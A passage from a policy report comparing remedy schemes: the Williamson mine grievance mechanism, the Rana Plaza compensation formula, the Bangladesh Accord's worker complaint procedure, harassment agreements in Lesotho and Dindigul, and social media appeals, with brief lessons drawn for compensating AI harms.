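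Until March 2025, lawyers also drafted review applications without full access to the case files, so the grounds were often thin. By May 2025, Petra and complainants had requested 297 reviews, and the Review Panel had completed 225. The monitors read a sample and thought the panel's reasoning was fair, but they did not publish how many decisions the panel changed. For comparison, 19 of 31 appeals at Porgera succeeded.

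The review rules favour the company in one respect, because Petra can challenge some large awards as incorrect while complainants cannot seek a review based on the amount. The monitors suggest that the panel could treat a very low award as "unreasonable", which is a ground complainants can use. The 635 people whose cases were ruled out of scope could not ask for a review.

Almost everyone the monitors met agreed that violence by guards and police around the mine had become rare, and most credited the IGM's presence. The monitors did not manage to meet the police or the magistrates on that visit, and guards may have changed their behaviour for other reasons. Still, for people who live beside the mine, the drop in violence may be worth more than the compensation, and the payment figures don't include it.

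### Joining the lawsuit or using the mechanism

The 72 people in the London lawsuit settled a year after Leigh Day notified Petra of the first claims. Everyone else waited another 18 months for the IGM to open, and the monitors did not see any remedy decisions until their August 2024 visit. At Montepuez, the 273 claimants settled two years before other victims could file a complaint.

Petra's account of the settlement doesn't include the amount each claimant received, so the two routes can be compared on speed but not on payment amounts. The Porgera settlements suggest that claimants with their own lawyers also get more money, though a different company made those payments.

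The mechanism's advantage is that it can reach more people than a lawsuit. Williamson's panel had accepted 716 cases by May 2025, ten times the number of people in the lawsuit. A law firm working on another continent could hardly have taken on thousands of claims, many of them old and poorly documented. But the IGM exists only because Petra agreed to create it to settle the lawsuit. A court that few victims can reach may therefore still help many others, if the settlement includes them.

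The Montepuez settlement meant that victims who came forward later could not hire Leigh Day. A better settlement would let them choose any lawyer, and it would set deadlines for opening the grievance mechanism and paying awards, though the company might then offer less money.

### Is company control the problem?

Critics of company grievance mechanisms cite North Mara, Montepuez and two other African mines as evidence. They argue that in the remedy gap, the company accused of the harm can decide how to investigate, what proof to require and how much to pay. The eight effectiveness criteria don't prevent this, because they leave the company in control of the procedure.

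The critics find the same faults at all four mines: secrecy and poor consultation, unclear procedures, complainants with far less information than the company, and unpredictable remedies. At the Kamoa-Kakula copper mine in the Democratic Republic of Congo, for example, Ivanhoe Mines has published how many grievances it received and resolved, but little about how it decided them. At Rio Tinto's QMM mine in Madagascar, villagers had filed more than 8,700 complaints about lost land and livelihoods by July 2022. Under Rio Tinto's policy, the company should share anonymised grievance data with host communities, but little about the outcomes is public.

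The four mines were chosen because they had serious problems, and much of the evidence comes from campaign groups, so we can't tell from these cases how common such failures are. But the explanation fits North Mara well, because the company there appointed the decision-makers, rejected nearly every complaint of excessive force and could let the mechanism lapse.

The critics prefer an independent mechanism and cite Williamson as an example. Its results partly support them. The panel accepted 41% of the cases it decided, compared with 7% at North Mara, although the claims and the evidence may have differed. Williamson also publishes figures that let outsiders find its faults.

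However, several of those faults are ones the critics blame on company control. Lawyers worked without the files, and men with similar injuries could receive very different sums. The IGM planned a girls' school dormitory as a collective remedy and held meetings about it in 12 villages, but the community groups the monitors interviewed knew almost nothing of the plan.

Montepuez also complicates the argument. The critics count it as a company mechanism and Williamson as an independent one, but the two are built in much the same way. Both came out of a Leigh Day settlement, and both have a separate secretariat, fact-finders, an expert panel, a monitor and company funding. If Williamson counts as independent, the delays at Montepuez are evidence about independent mechanisms too.

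Where there is no usable court, it therefore seems necessary to take decisions away from the company, but doing so doesn't provide enough investigators or good lawyers. Williamson's grievance process had 26 staff and service providers in 2023 and 55 by May 2025. The monitors link the recent progress to this growth, and many people would probably have been paid sooner if Petra had funded a larger team from the start.

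### When the company that pays is in trouble

The panel at Williamson can decide what a person should receive, but Petra funds the remedies. In May 2025 Petra sold its stake in the mine to Pink Diamonds Investments for up to $16 million. Petra said it would continue the funding, which the IGM Independent Monitor regarded as a continuing legal duty under the 2021 settlement. Unlike the change of ownership at North Mara, the sale did not end the grievance mechanism. Local people still asked the monitors whether the new owner would keep addressing past abuses after the IGM closed.

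Later figures give amounts of money but not numbers of people. Petra Diamonds' *Interim results for the six months ended 31 December 2025* (2026) show that the company paid $1 million in claims in that half-year and expected to pay another $6.6 million. At that rate, the remaining payments would take more than three years. The IGM stopped accepting returning claimants after 31 December 2025, except in probate cases. Any of the 2,043 people whom staff had not reached by then have probably lost their chance of a remedy.

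The $6.6 million is an accounting estimate of future costs, not cash set aside for claimants. That difference became more important in 2026. In October, Petra Diamonds warned investors that the audit of its accounts to June was late (*Delay in Publication of Annual Results*, 2026). In November, *Petra Diamonds ties up Cullinan output for $20m lifeline amid debt pressure* (Mckay, 2026) reported that the company's shares were suspended and its net debt had reached $348 million. One of its two remaining mines was closing, and its senior lender had agreed to hold off enforcing defaults for up to a year.

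If Petra fails, its secured lenders will probably be paid before people with signed agreements. A settlement can reduce this risk by requiring the company to put the money in a trust before the first complaint arrives. The company would have to find the cash earlier and guess how much to set aside, but claimants' payments would no longer depend on its survival.

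## Rana Plaza: compensating the victims of a factory collapse by formula

The Rana Plaza building in Savar, near Dhaka, Bangladesh, collapsed on 24 April 2013 and killed at least 1,134 people, almost all of them garment workers. By October 2015, survivors and bereaved families had received about $34 million for lost income. The awards were based on a published formula, and claimants did not have to prove anyone's fault or sign a legal waiver. But the money came from voluntary donations, and many people with approved awards waited months until donors had given enough to pay them in full.

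### The collapse and the missing insurance

Five factories on the upper floors made clothes for at least 29 European and North American companies. Cracks appeared in the walls on 23 April, and everyone left the building. The next day, the shops and offices below stayed closed but the factories reopened, and workers who were afraid to go in reportedly risked losing up to a month's pay. When the power failed that morning, four diesel generators started, and the building collapsed. *Workers' Right to Compensation after Garment Factory Disasters* (Prentice 2018) reports that the factories had passed private audits even though the top floors were illegal.

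Bangladesh had no national injury insurance. Its Labour Act required each employer to compensate its own workers, and the collapse had put most of these employers out of business. The amounts were also small, with 100,000 taka due for a death, or about $1,300 at the rate of 77 taka to the dollar used here. The Act's list of disabling injuries included amputations, blindness and deafness, but omitted spinal injuries, paralysed limbs and psychological harm.

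The international standard for work injury compensation is Convention 121 of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency. It entitles injured workers and the families of the dead to part of the lost wage for as long as the loss lasts, plus medical care. The ILO's *Rana Plaza Compensation Scheme* (2015) gives the example of a worker earning 3,000 taka a month who dies, leaving a widow of 25 and two small children. Meeting the standard for this family would take at least 600,000 taka, six times what the Labour Act offered.

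In September 2013 the Bangladeshi government, employers, unions, clothing brands and campaigners formed a committee to design a compensation scheme, with the ILO as neutral chair. Primark, Loblaw, El Corte Inglés and Bonmarché held the brands' seats. The members signed an agreement, the Rana Plaza Arrangement, that November. Unlike at Porgera, where Barrick had written the rules alone, unions and campaigners negotiated them with the companies, although no survivor had a seat.

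### Making a claim

Staff telephoned known survivors and relatives, told them which documents to bring and booked appointments. They then helped each person fill in a form and open a bank account, as the Rana Plaza Arrangement's *How were claims submitted and processed?* describes. Injured workers normally had a medical assessment the same day at a nearby rehabilitation centre. Software calculated the award, three independent commissioners checked it, and the committee approved it for payment.

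Claimants had to show that the worker had been at Rana Plaza, what the worker earned, and either the extent of the injury or their own relationship to the dead worker. This was sometimes hard, because official lists of the missing did not match and some families needed DNA tests to identify a body. But nobody had to show that a factory owner or a brand had been negligent, which could have taken years in court. After receiving an award, claimants had 30 days to ask for corrections, but only of clerical, arithmetical or factual errors.

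### The formula, term by term

The Rana Plaza Arrangement's *How were claims for deceased and injured workers calculated?* sets out two calculations:

- For an injured worker, monthly payment = disability percentage × 60% × reference wage.
- For a dead or missing worker's family, monthly payment = replacement rate × reference wage.

The reference wage was the worker's pay at the time of the collapse, raised to match the higher pay scale that Bangladesh adopted in late 2013. The disability percentage came from the medical assessment. The replacement rate was 50% for one dependant, 55% for two and 60% for three or more. Payments would rise by 6% a year to account for inflation and last for the person's expected lifetime, or until age 18 for a child.

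No institution in Bangladesh could pay thousands of pensions for decades, so the scheme converted each pension into a lump sum. It assumed that claimants could earn 8.1% interest, so it counted a payment due in *t* years at (1.06 ÷ 1.081)^*t* of its value at today's prices. That is 82% after ten years and 37% after fifty.

Suppose a worker with a reference wage of 6,000 taka died, leaving a 25-year-old widow and children aged five and three. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the widow lives for exactly 50 more years, although the scheme used a UN mortality table.

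| Years | Dependants | Rate | Monthly payment, today's prices (taka) | Value as a lump sum (taka) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–13 | Widow and two children | 60% | 3,600 | 496,000 |
| 14–15 | Widow and one child | 55% | 3,300 | 60,000 |
| 16–50 | Widow | 50% | 3,000 | 679,000 |
| Total | | | | 1,235,000 |

The family would be entitled to about $16,000, less any advance already received. The ILO and Prentice both say that children counted as dependants until 25, not 18, which would add only about 3% to this family's award.

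For an injured worker on the same wage with a 30% disability and 45 years to live, the monthly payment is 0.30 × 0.60 × 6,000 = 1,080 taka, and the lump sum is about 387,000 taka, or $5,000.

The disability percentage was the least certain part of the calculation. The rehabilitation centre measured how well people could function on the day of the assessment, using scales meant for tracking a patient's progress. An ILO doctor who reviewed nearly 250 files found that assessors had treated all psychological harm as temporary, without scientific support. Other errors favoured claimants, such as counting the reduced mobility of late pregnancy as disability. The centre had already assessed about 1,800 people by the time the doctor arrived.

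### Minimum awards

Many awards were lower than people had expected, particularly for lighter injuries. In December 2014 the committee agreed to top up the smallest ones. According to the Clean Clothes Campaign's *Rana Plaza Three Years On*, the family of each dead or missing worker would get at least 1,050,000 taka ($13,600). The minimum for injured workers ranged from 105,000 taka for minor or temporary injuries to 1,050,000 for life-changing ones.

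The family in the table was above the minimum. But if the same worker had left only a mother expected to live another 20 years, the mother would have received about 596,000 taka under the formula, plus a top-up of 454,000 to reach the minimum. In October 2015 the scheme paid top-ups to 3,120 of its 5,109 beneficiaries, so the minimum seems to have determined the final amount for about three in five of them.

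The ILO's experts had warned that, because the fund was short of money, higher minimums would take money from the worst injured to pay people with slight injuries or none. They objected more strongly to the committee's provisional cap of 2.5 million taka, which would reduce payments to severely disabled workers and large families. They were right about the cap, but a minimum is easier to justify than a cap, because a formula based on very low wages produces very low awards, and Bangladesh had no unemployment insurance to help people who could not return to work.

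### Who received the money

The Rana Plaza Arrangement's *The Rana Plaza Donors Trust Fund* gives the final totals paid for loss of income. The Trust Fund paid $18.47 million. Primark paid $12.49 million to 1,154 people through its own scheme for New Wave Bottoms, one of the five factories. The Bangladeshi prime minister's relief fund had paid another $3.05 million soon after the disaster.

The figures differ because they were taken at different dates and some count people rather than claims. The Rana Plaza Arrangement had 2,798 claims when it closed the process in September 2014, counting one claim per worker even if several relatives shared it. Late claims raised the total to 2,871 in 2015, according to RMG Bangladesh, which expected another 20 to 30. This fits Prentice's final figure of 2,895. The figure of 5,109 beneficiaries counts people, so it can include several relatives of one worker.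 The Clean Clothes Campaign's breakdown into survivors and dependants adds up to 4,586 people, and the difference from 5,109 remains unexplained.

The 2,895 claims covered 868 dead or missing workers and 2,027 survivors, some of them without physical injuries. Primark's scheme covered another 267 dead or missing workers. The total of 1,135 is almost exactly the official death toll, so the two schemes seem to have reached the families of practically everyone who died. None of the mining schemes has evidence of similar coverage. Reaching the families was easier because the collapse happened on one date in one place and there was a list of employees. A schedule of awards for AI harm would seldom have these advantages.

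Primark's payments averaged about $10,800 per person, compared with $3,600 from the Trust Fund. The Trust Fund deducted what people had already received from the prime minister's fund, but adding all of that money back would raise its average only to about $4,200. Deaths made up 40% of Primark's claims and 30% of the Trust Fund's, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because Primark also used a different method to assess injuries and losses. The committee compared Primark's awards with its own formula and could ask for more where they fell short, but it did not raise everyone else's awards to Primark's level. Two workers with the same injury could therefore receive different amounts depending on which floor they had worked on.

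### Donations with no set share

The committee calculated what victims were owed but not what each company should pay. It asked brands to decide how much to contribute based on their size and their links to the building and to Bangladesh, and let them keep the amount secret. The scheme was still $9 million short in March 2015, according to the Clean Clothes Campaign's *Compensating the Victims of Rana Plaza* (2015).

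The target had already fallen from $40 million to $30 million, a total that included Primark's payments and the prime minister's fund. The estimate fell because medical assessments had found fewer severe permanent injuries than expected, not because awards were cut. Some of the reduction may still reflect how the centre measured disability, particularly how it treated psychological harm.

Claimants received 40% of their awards by December 2014 and another 30% in April 2015. A large anonymous donation covered the remaining shortfall that June, and the final 30% arrived in July, more than two years after the collapse. Paying in instalments did some harm. Prentice reports that people hesitated to start a business with the first payments because they could not know when, or whether, the rest would come.

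Benetton's contribution shows how a set share might have worked. The company hired the accounting firm PwC to calculate a fair amount. PwC's *Benetton's "Scheme of Compensation" for Rana Plaza victims* (2015) divided the 266,854 shirts Benetton had bought by the building's estimated annual output of 14.5 million pieces. This gave 1.84%, or $550,000 of the $30 million. Using two years of output halved that amount. Benetton eventually gave $1.1 million, after a long public campaign against it.

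Any such formula can lead to arguments about which period and units to use and who else should pay. After a fire at another Bangladeshi factory in 2010, the parties agreed that brands would pay 45%, the factory owner 28%, the employers' association 18% and the government 9%. The same split at Rana Plaza would have required the brands to pay $13.5 million of the $30 million, and factory owners who were out of business to pay $8.4 million. Fixed shares therefore need a rule for covering anyone who can't pay.

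Voluntary giving had advantages. Companies could contribute without admitting liability, and some with no known link to the building, including H&M and Gap, did so. Voluntary giving worked better after the 2012 fire at the Tazreen factory, also in Savar. Once the Tazreen compensation scheme was set up in 2015, a few donors quickly provided $2.5 million, and it finished paying victims within a year. But the scheme needed much less money than Rana Plaza's, and two foundations gave $1 million each.

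At Rana Plaza, a brand could give little or nothing and hope that others would cover the shortfall. Carrefour, which the Clean Clothes Campaign linked to the building and called one of the biggest buyers in Bangladesh, had given nothing by March 2015. Public pressure led some brands to give more. The Children's Place raised its contribution from an estimated $450,000 at that point to more than $2 million. Few accidents will attract a campaign of that size, so victims should not have to depend on one. It would have been better to agree on each brand's share at the start, and better still to have collected the money before the building collapsed.

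### What the awards left out

The awards covered lost income but not pain and suffering, which Convention 121 does not cover. The scheme arranged medical care separately. Some labour groups on the committee wanted to add damages for pain and suffering, or to base awards on a living wage so that victims would not get low compensation because they had been paid poverty wages. The companies replied that damages for pain normally follow a court's finding of liability, and ILO staff feared setting a precedent that later schemes could not afford. The compromise was to use the higher 2013 pay scale.

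The Rana Plaza Arrangement did not pay for pain and suffering, but victims kept their right to sue those responsible for it, according to the Arrangement's *How were claims calculated?* An earlier fund, for victims of the 2005 Spectrum factory collapse, paid for pain and suffering but required victims to waive their right to sue. Rana Plaza is good evidence that companies will sometimes pay without a waiver, at least under heavy public pressure. The right to sue had produced little by April 2016, because cases in Bangladesh, Canada and the United States were all still in progress. Campaigners expected them to take several more years.

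### From a disaster fund to insurance

Brands also signed a binding safety agreement after the collapse, but workers injured in smaller accidents still had no proper insurance. In June 2022 Bangladesh started a pilot Employment Injury Scheme for about 2.8 million workers in export garment factories. Injured workers do not have to prove fault, and they receive monthly benefits instead of a lump sum that has to last a lifetime.

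Brands' contributions to Bangladesh's Employment Injury Scheme remain voluntary. According to Moazzem, Shibly and Gomes (2025), in *The Employment Injury Scheme (EIS) of Bangladesh*, participating brands pay 0.019% of the value of the clothes they buy there, or $19,000 a year for a brand that buys $100 million worth. The number of contributing brands had risen from seven to 62 by June 2025. The scheme is a clear improvement on the Rana Plaza arrangement, because every participant pays at the same rate and the money arrives before an accident happens.

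Moazzem and colleagues also found that employers were reluctant to report accidents and workers feared retaliation if they did. Few workers knew about the scheme, those who could not read well struggled with the paperwork, and male relatives sometimes handled women's claims. A permanent national scheme, funded by employers, is planned next and is provisionally estimated to cost about $1 per worker per year. In mid-2025 the parties still disagreed about whether to amend the Labour Act or pass a separate law. The pilot is due to end in June 2027, but a German and EU project that supports it, described in GIZ's *Social Protection for Workers in the Textile and Leather Sector (SOSI)* (2025), runs only until December 2026.

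## Garment workers' complaints backed by binding agreements with brands

Three weeks after the Rana Plaza collapse, clothing brands and unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a contract the unions can enforce. It lets garment workers complain about safety to someone other than their employer, and a factory that refuses to fix safety problems can lose its customers. Workers had filed 4,296 safety complaints by November 2025, and perhaps half led to a remedy. Another 8,916 complaints fell outside the scheme's scope. A plan to accept many of them stalled in 2026 after factory owners objected.

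The Accord's own staff handled complaints until June 2020, when the RMG ("ready-made garments") Sustainability Council (RSC) took over. Unions, brands and factory owners have equal representation on the RSC, according to Global Rights Compliance's *Access To Remedy* (2021). The contract between brands and unions continues as the International Accord, and a record 300 brands had signed it by September 2026, according to the International Accord (2026).

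### From a phone call to a binding order

Most workers learn of the procedure at meetings that the RSC holds for a factory's whole workforce. By November 2025 the RSC and the Accord had held 4,330 of these meetings and reached about 2.9 million workers, according to the RMG Sustainability Council's *Monthly Report November 2025* (2026). The RMG Sustainability Council's *Standard Operating Procedure for the RSC Occupational Safety and Health Complaints Mechanism* (2024) sets out what happens next:

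1. A worker, or a representative she chooses, contacts the RSC by phone, email, post or its website. The hotline is open from 8 am to 6 pm, Sunday to Thursday, when many workers are at their machines.
2. A complaint specialist phones or messages her for details and evidence, and decides whether the problem counts as a safety issue.
3. The specialist or a technical expert can visit the factory without warning, tour the building and check its records.
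4. The RSC sends its findings to the factory, the brands that buy from it and the relevant union. It states the remedy it requires and sets a deadline.
5. If the factory agrees, the specialist checks that it has delivered the remedy. If the factory denies the allegation, the RSC can investigate further or hold a hearing, even if one side stays away.
6. If the two sides cannot agree on a solution, the RSC issues a binding decision.

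The RSC announces its findings to the whole factory if a hazard affects many people. After closing a complaint, it publishes a summary without the worker's name.

"Safety" here includes sick leave, maternity pay, forced overtime, sexual harassment and violence, but not ordinary wages or holiday bonuses. Only 78 of the 1,217 safety complaints filed between June 2020 and June 2023 concerned the building, fire protection, wiring or boilers, according to the RMG Sustainability Council's *Occupational Safety and Health Complaints Mechanism* (2023). Brands and unions created the procedure after a building collapsed, but workers mostly use it to complain about how managers treat them.

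The written procedure has become less predictable. In 2023 the RSC removed the Accord's section on priorities and expected timescales, and the current text does not state how strong the proof must be. A factory that ignores the RSC gets at most two reminders, with a week to answer, but the worker is given no expected date for a decision.

### When a factory refuses

The RSC can escalate a case through three stages if a factory keeps investigators out, gives false information, misses a deadline or ignores a binding decision. At the third stage, the signatory brands must stop buying from the factory, and the industry associations withhold documents it needs to export. A factory could more easily ignore one brand acting alone, since it could sell to the others.

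In November 2025, 341 of the programme's 1,881 factories were in the first two stages of escalation, and another 514 had left escalation by fixing the problem. Three reached the final stage that month. Most factories that had been escalated and stayed in the programme had therefore complied. But the figures leave out factories that brands had already dropped, and they combine complaints with overdue repairs, so they don't measure how often escalation won a remedy for an individual worker.

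A factory that loses its customers could also close, leaving the complainant and her colleagues without jobs. The sanction works best as a threat, and the two earlier stages give the owner time to comply.

### Protection against reprisal

A worker who complains to the RSC has a right to protection from dismissal, threats and harassment, even if her complaint turns out not to concern safety. If a manager punishes her, she can bring a new complaint and claim the pay she lost. If the factory refuses to remedy the retaliation, it faces the same escalation.

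Confidentiality helps most when a complaint is about a shared danger, such as a locked fire exit, because anyone in the building could have reported it. A worker who wants her own job back has to tell the factory who she is. Two workers who said they had been forced to resign dropped their complaints in May 2020 because they feared retaliation, according to the RMG Sustainability Council's *Archive of complaints closed by Accord*.

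The RSC received only 29 complaints of reprisal in its first three years. This may be because managers seldom retaliated, or because workers who lost their jobs saw no point in calling again. The RSC could find out by phoning every complainant a few months after closing the case.

### Taking a brand to arbitration

Escalation works only if brands stop buying, and the contract binds them to do so. Under the 2013 Accord, a union could take a dispute with a brand to a steering committee with equal numbers of brand and union seats. The committee had 21 days to decide. Either side could then go to binding arbitration, and courts in the brand's home country could enforce the award.

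Two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, brought two such cases in 2016 at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. They accused two brands, whose names remain secret, of failing to make suppliers fix hazards on time and failing to ensure suppliers could afford the repairs. Both brands settled before the arbitrators ruled on whether they had broken the contract. The terms of the first settlement are confidential. In the second, reached in January 2018, the brand agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a fund the unions ran for supply chain workers.

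The $2 million averages roughly $13,000 per factory, which is useful but would not pay for major structural work. No individual complainant received compensation through these cases, and workers cannot start an arbitration themselves. They benefit indirectly, because a brand that keeps buying from a factory after the last stage of escalation risks an expensive claim.

Arbitration also binds only the companies that sign. IndustriALL's *Brands and trade unions renew Pakistan Accord* reports that more than 100 brands had re-signed a similar agreement for Pakistan by early 2026 but that four, including Hugo Boss and LPP, did not intend to. A factory that loses its other customers can still sell to these four. Binding contracts between AI companies would have the same weakness.

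### How many complaints led to a remedy

The RSC publishes totals for complaints received and closed since 2014, but its monthly report breaks down the results only for safety complaints closed that month. Of the 70 it closed in November 2025, it classed 41 as resolved and five as "not sustained". Workers withdrew 12, and the RSC lost contact with the complainant in ten. The other two belonged to another department or concerned a factory outside the programme. The last row of this table assumes that the November results were typical.

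| Stage, August 2014 to November 2025 | Complaints | Share of the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Lodged | 13,212 | |
| Within the safety scope | 4,296 | 33% |
| Closed | 3,775 | 88% |
| Resolved (estimate) | 2,200 | 59% |

On this estimate, about half of all safety complaints and a sixth of everything workers lodged led to a resolution, but one month is a small sample. The RSC's figures for its first three years give a lower rate of 41%, with 505 complaints resolved and 1,217 safety complaints received, though some were probably still open.

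The RSC does not publish the share of complaints it upheld. In November 2025 it resolved eight times as many complaints as it found unsubstantiated, whereas the panel at the Williamson mine rejected more cases than it accepted. These results are hard to compare, because many of the RSC's resolutions are agreements rather than rulings, and a missing maternity payment is easier to prove than a beating from ten years ago.

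The counts also miss some remedies. A single complaint can cover a whole workforce's unpaid wages, and some workers withdraw their complaints because the factory has already given them what they wanted. One worker in the archive withdrew in May 2020 after getting their job back.

According to the International Accord's *Expansion of the Worker Complaints Mechanism in Bangladesh* (2025), workers have obtained reinstatement, maternity pay and leave, sick leave, and compensation for injuries and deaths. Factories have also disciplined or trained staff and taken steps to prevent forced overtime. These remedies often matter more than a small payment would. A worker at Belamy Textiles, for example, lost their job in 2020 for being absent while sick, although the factory's medical officer had declared them unfit for work. The factory reinstated them, and the Accord confirmed this with the worker.

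Less than two weeks after that complaint, a worker at Euphoria Apparels reported having to resign over an absence that was also due to illness. The Accord ruled this one out of scope and forwarded it to the factory, the brands and the unions. The short summaries may leave out differences between the two cases, but it is hard to see how either worker could have predicted whether their complaint would be ruled in scope.

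Delay is a growing problem. The RSC received 255 safety complaints in November 2025 and closed 70, which left 521 open. At that pace, it would need more than seven months to clear them even with no new complaints. The average number it received each month had already doubled, from about 33 in its first three years to 65 since.

### A favourable study by the Accord's allies

The most detailed outside assessment is the International Labor Rights Forum's *Calling for Remedy* (2019). Its researchers examined the procedure, the complaints, the Accord's responses and the resolutions, and interviewed workers in October 2018 for case studies of two factories. They concluded that the mechanism was independent, secured remedies and protected workers from retaliation. They also concluded that many workers fired for reporting hazards would not have got their jobs back without it.

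The study's publishers had a stake in this conclusion. The International Labor Rights Forum and three other campaign groups had signed the Accord as witnesses, and they released the report days before a court hearing in Bangladesh that could have shut down the Accord's operations. The Clean Clothes Campaign's announcement of the study, *Safety program established six years ago in Bangladesh has saved lives* (2019), called its success "one more reason" for the Accord to stay. Two case studies can show that the procedure can protect a worker, but not how often it does.

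The study also compared the Accord with the government's labour inspectorate. The inspectorate's online database listed 25 complaints since 2014, none about safety, while the Accord had received 1,329, including 917 about safety. Workers could complain anonymously to the Accord but not to the government, and the Accord had told more than 1.6 million of them how to complain.

The government had resolved 13 of the 25 complaints it received (52%), about the same share as the estimate for the Accord and the RSC, but hardly anyone used the government's system.

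### The dispute over wages and other complaints

Two-thirds of complaints concern matters other than safety, such as unpaid wages or severance pay. The RSC forwards these to the factory, its brands and any union, but does not investigate them. For about a year during the Covid-19 pandemic, the RSC and the Accord treated unpaid wages and some job losses as safety issues. Workers at DK Knitwear got their wages for March and April 2020 as a result.

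IndustriALL reported in 2023 that brands and unions had renewed the Accord and agreed to widen its scope after a pilot. The pilot ran from March to November 2024 at 503 factories supplying 100 brands. It covered complaints about wages, leave, contracts, discrimination, child and forced labour, and the right to join a union. The RSC fully resolved 139 of the 330 eligible complaints and partly resolved 46, or 56% in total. Workers settled another 12 outside the procedure. The remaining 133 were still open when the pilot ended, and the RSC handed them to the brands.

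The RSC's board decided on 20 October 2025 to go ahead with the change. Industry representatives on the board had opposed it, while buyers and unions supported it, according to The Financial Express. The Daily Star's *RMG Sustainability Council expands mandate beyond safety* reported that the first phase would start on 16 November with 58 brands and 1,185 factories. The rest would follow from May 2026.

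The main factory owners' association, the BGMEA, told its members not to answer any RSC letters about the new complaints, according to the trade publication Just Style. By 4 February 2026 the International Accord had put the expansion on hold and planned to start with selected factories and brands, to make sure they were ready and to avoid duplication. The work was still under way in June, according to IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Labour Rights* (2026), and in September the Accord still described the mechanism as a channel for health and safety concerns.

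The owners' concern about duplication is reasonable, because Bangladesh's labour law already covers wages and severance, and a factory could face two proceedings over the same pay. But the government's system had received only 25 complaints in about five years, so few cases would probably have been duplicated. Losing every major customer is also a harsh penalty for a dispute about overtime. It would be better to reserve the last stage of escalation for factories that ignore a binding decision, and to let the owner appeal first.

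Giving factory owners seats on the RSC probably makes its safety orders easier for factories to accept, but it also put the owners in a strong position to resist a wider scope. The contract between brands and unions could not impose that wider scope in practice, because the owners' association had not signed it.

### Lesotho and Dindigul: agreements on sexual harassment

Two smaller agreements apply the same idea to harassment at particular suppliers. Both followed serious abuse that the brands' own monitoring had not stopped.

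In Lesotho, the Worker Rights Consortium, an American labour monitoring group, found that supervisors at factories owned by the Taiwanese company Nien Hsing had coerced women into sex in return for keeping their jobs or getting better conditions. In August 2019 Levi Strauss, The Children's Place and Kontoor Brands, which owns Wrangler and Lee, signed agreements with local unions and women's organisations, as did Nien Hsing. The agreements covered five factories with about 10,000 workers.

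They set up an independent body to investigate complaints and decide on remedies. It can require Nien Hsing to discipline or dismiss a harasser, and the brands must cut their orders if the company does not comply. The power to order a dismissal matters because compensation alone does not put the harm right for a woman who still works under the supervisor who harassed her.

The agreement in Dindigul, in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, followed the January 2021 killing of Jeyasre Kathiravel, a young worker at the Natchi Apparel factory. Police charged her supervisor with murder. In April 2022 the factory's owner, Eastman Exports, signed an agreement with a women-led local union, the TTCU, and two labour rights groups. H&M made its own binding commitment, and Gap and PVH joined later. The agreement covers about 5,000 workers at Natchi and nearby spinning mills.

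Here the union selects and trains "shop floor monitors", workers who help colleagues report problems and try to solve them on the spot. Outside experts help handle harassment complaints. As in Lesotho, the brands must impose business consequences if the supplier breaks the agreement.

The parties' report on the first year counted 185 grievances, including 23 about gender-based violence or harassment, and described 98% of the total as resolved. That rate is much higher than the RSC's, but the parties assessed their own work, and monitors can settle many small problems in a day. Eastman had another strong reason to cooperate, because US customs blocked imports from Natchi for several weeks in 2022 over suspected forced labour.

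The number of grievances is more informative. Dindigul had about 37 a year for every 1,000 workers. The RSC received about 2,600 complaints of all kinds a year between July 2023 and November 2025, or about one for every 1,000 workers if its factories employ 2.5 million people. Conditions at Dindigul are unlikely to have been so much worse. More likely, people tell a trusted colleague nearby about problems they would not phone a hotline to report. Training that many monitors for every factory in Bangladesh would cost far more than running a call centre.

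### Hotlines and audits without a penalty

Many brands rely instead on their own hotlines and on auditors who check factories against a code of conduct. The brand decides whether to act on what it learns, and no union can take it to arbitration if it keeps ordering from a factory that violates the code. The factories at Rana Plaza had passed audits before the building collapsed, and the brands' monitoring at Nien Hsing did not uncover the sexual coercion there. Audits are also a poor way to get redress because they are meant to list a factory's faults, not to repay or reinstate workers.

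There are few comparable figures on what callers to brand hotlines received. The closest substitute is the RSC's record on complaints outside its scope. These come from the same workers at the same factories, but the RSC only passes them on, and the factory and its brands decide whether to act. The RSC's monthly figures list 8,855 of these 8,916 complaints (99%) as closed. That is a higher rate than for safety complaints, but "closed" here mostly means that the complaint was forwarded. The RMG Sustainability Council's *Occupational Safety and Health Complaints Mechanism* page confirms that staff do not investigate or verify out-of-scope complaints.

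Some of the workers whose complaints were forwarded must have been paid, since brands and unions sometimes follow up, but nobody has published how many received anything. In the pilot, staff investigated the same kinds of complaint under the safety procedure and recorded a full or partial remedy in 56% of eligible cases. The pilot covered a selected group of brands and factories, and its results cannot separate the effect of the investigation from that of the threatened penalty.

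## Appeals against social media platforms: internal review, Meta's Oversight Board and Europe's dispute bodies

A social media user who thinks a platform wrongly removed a post, suspended an account or left abuse online can first ask the platform to review its decision. Users of Facebook, Instagram and Threads can then appeal to Meta's Oversight Board, and users in the European Union can go to an independent dispute settlement body. Internal reviews correct far more decisions than the other two routes. In the EU, they led platforms to reverse nearly 50 million decisions in two years. The Oversight Board can overrule Meta, but it issues about one decision for every 8,600 appeals. The European bodies decide thousands of cases a year, but platforms don't have to follow their rulings, and Meta usually seems not to.

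### Internal appeals

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to run an internal complaints system and to review contested decisions promptly. Users can contest a removal, a suspension, a cut in a post's visibility or the rejection of their report of illegal content. In the two years after the law took full effect in February 2024, users contested about 165 million decisions and platforms reversed around 30% of them, according to European Commission figures in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026).

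That is roughly 68,000 reversals a day, far more cases than any mine or garment scheme remedies. Platforms can do this cheaply because they already hold what the user wants back. They can restore a post as soon as they reverse a decision, without the agreements and payments that delayed remedies at the Williamson mine.

The 30% figure doesn't show how many mistakes remain. The roughly 115 million refusals must include both spammers who had nothing to lose by appealing and people the platform wronged twice. The platform is judging its own decisions, and the Commission's figures include no independent check of a sample of refusals. Some indirect evidence comes from Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute settlement body in Dublin, which disagreed with the platform in 52% of the removals it was able to review. It expects users to complain to the platform first, so many of them had presumably already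 lost an internal appeal. But users who persist probably have stronger cases than those who give up, so the 52% rate can't be applied to all 115 million refusals.

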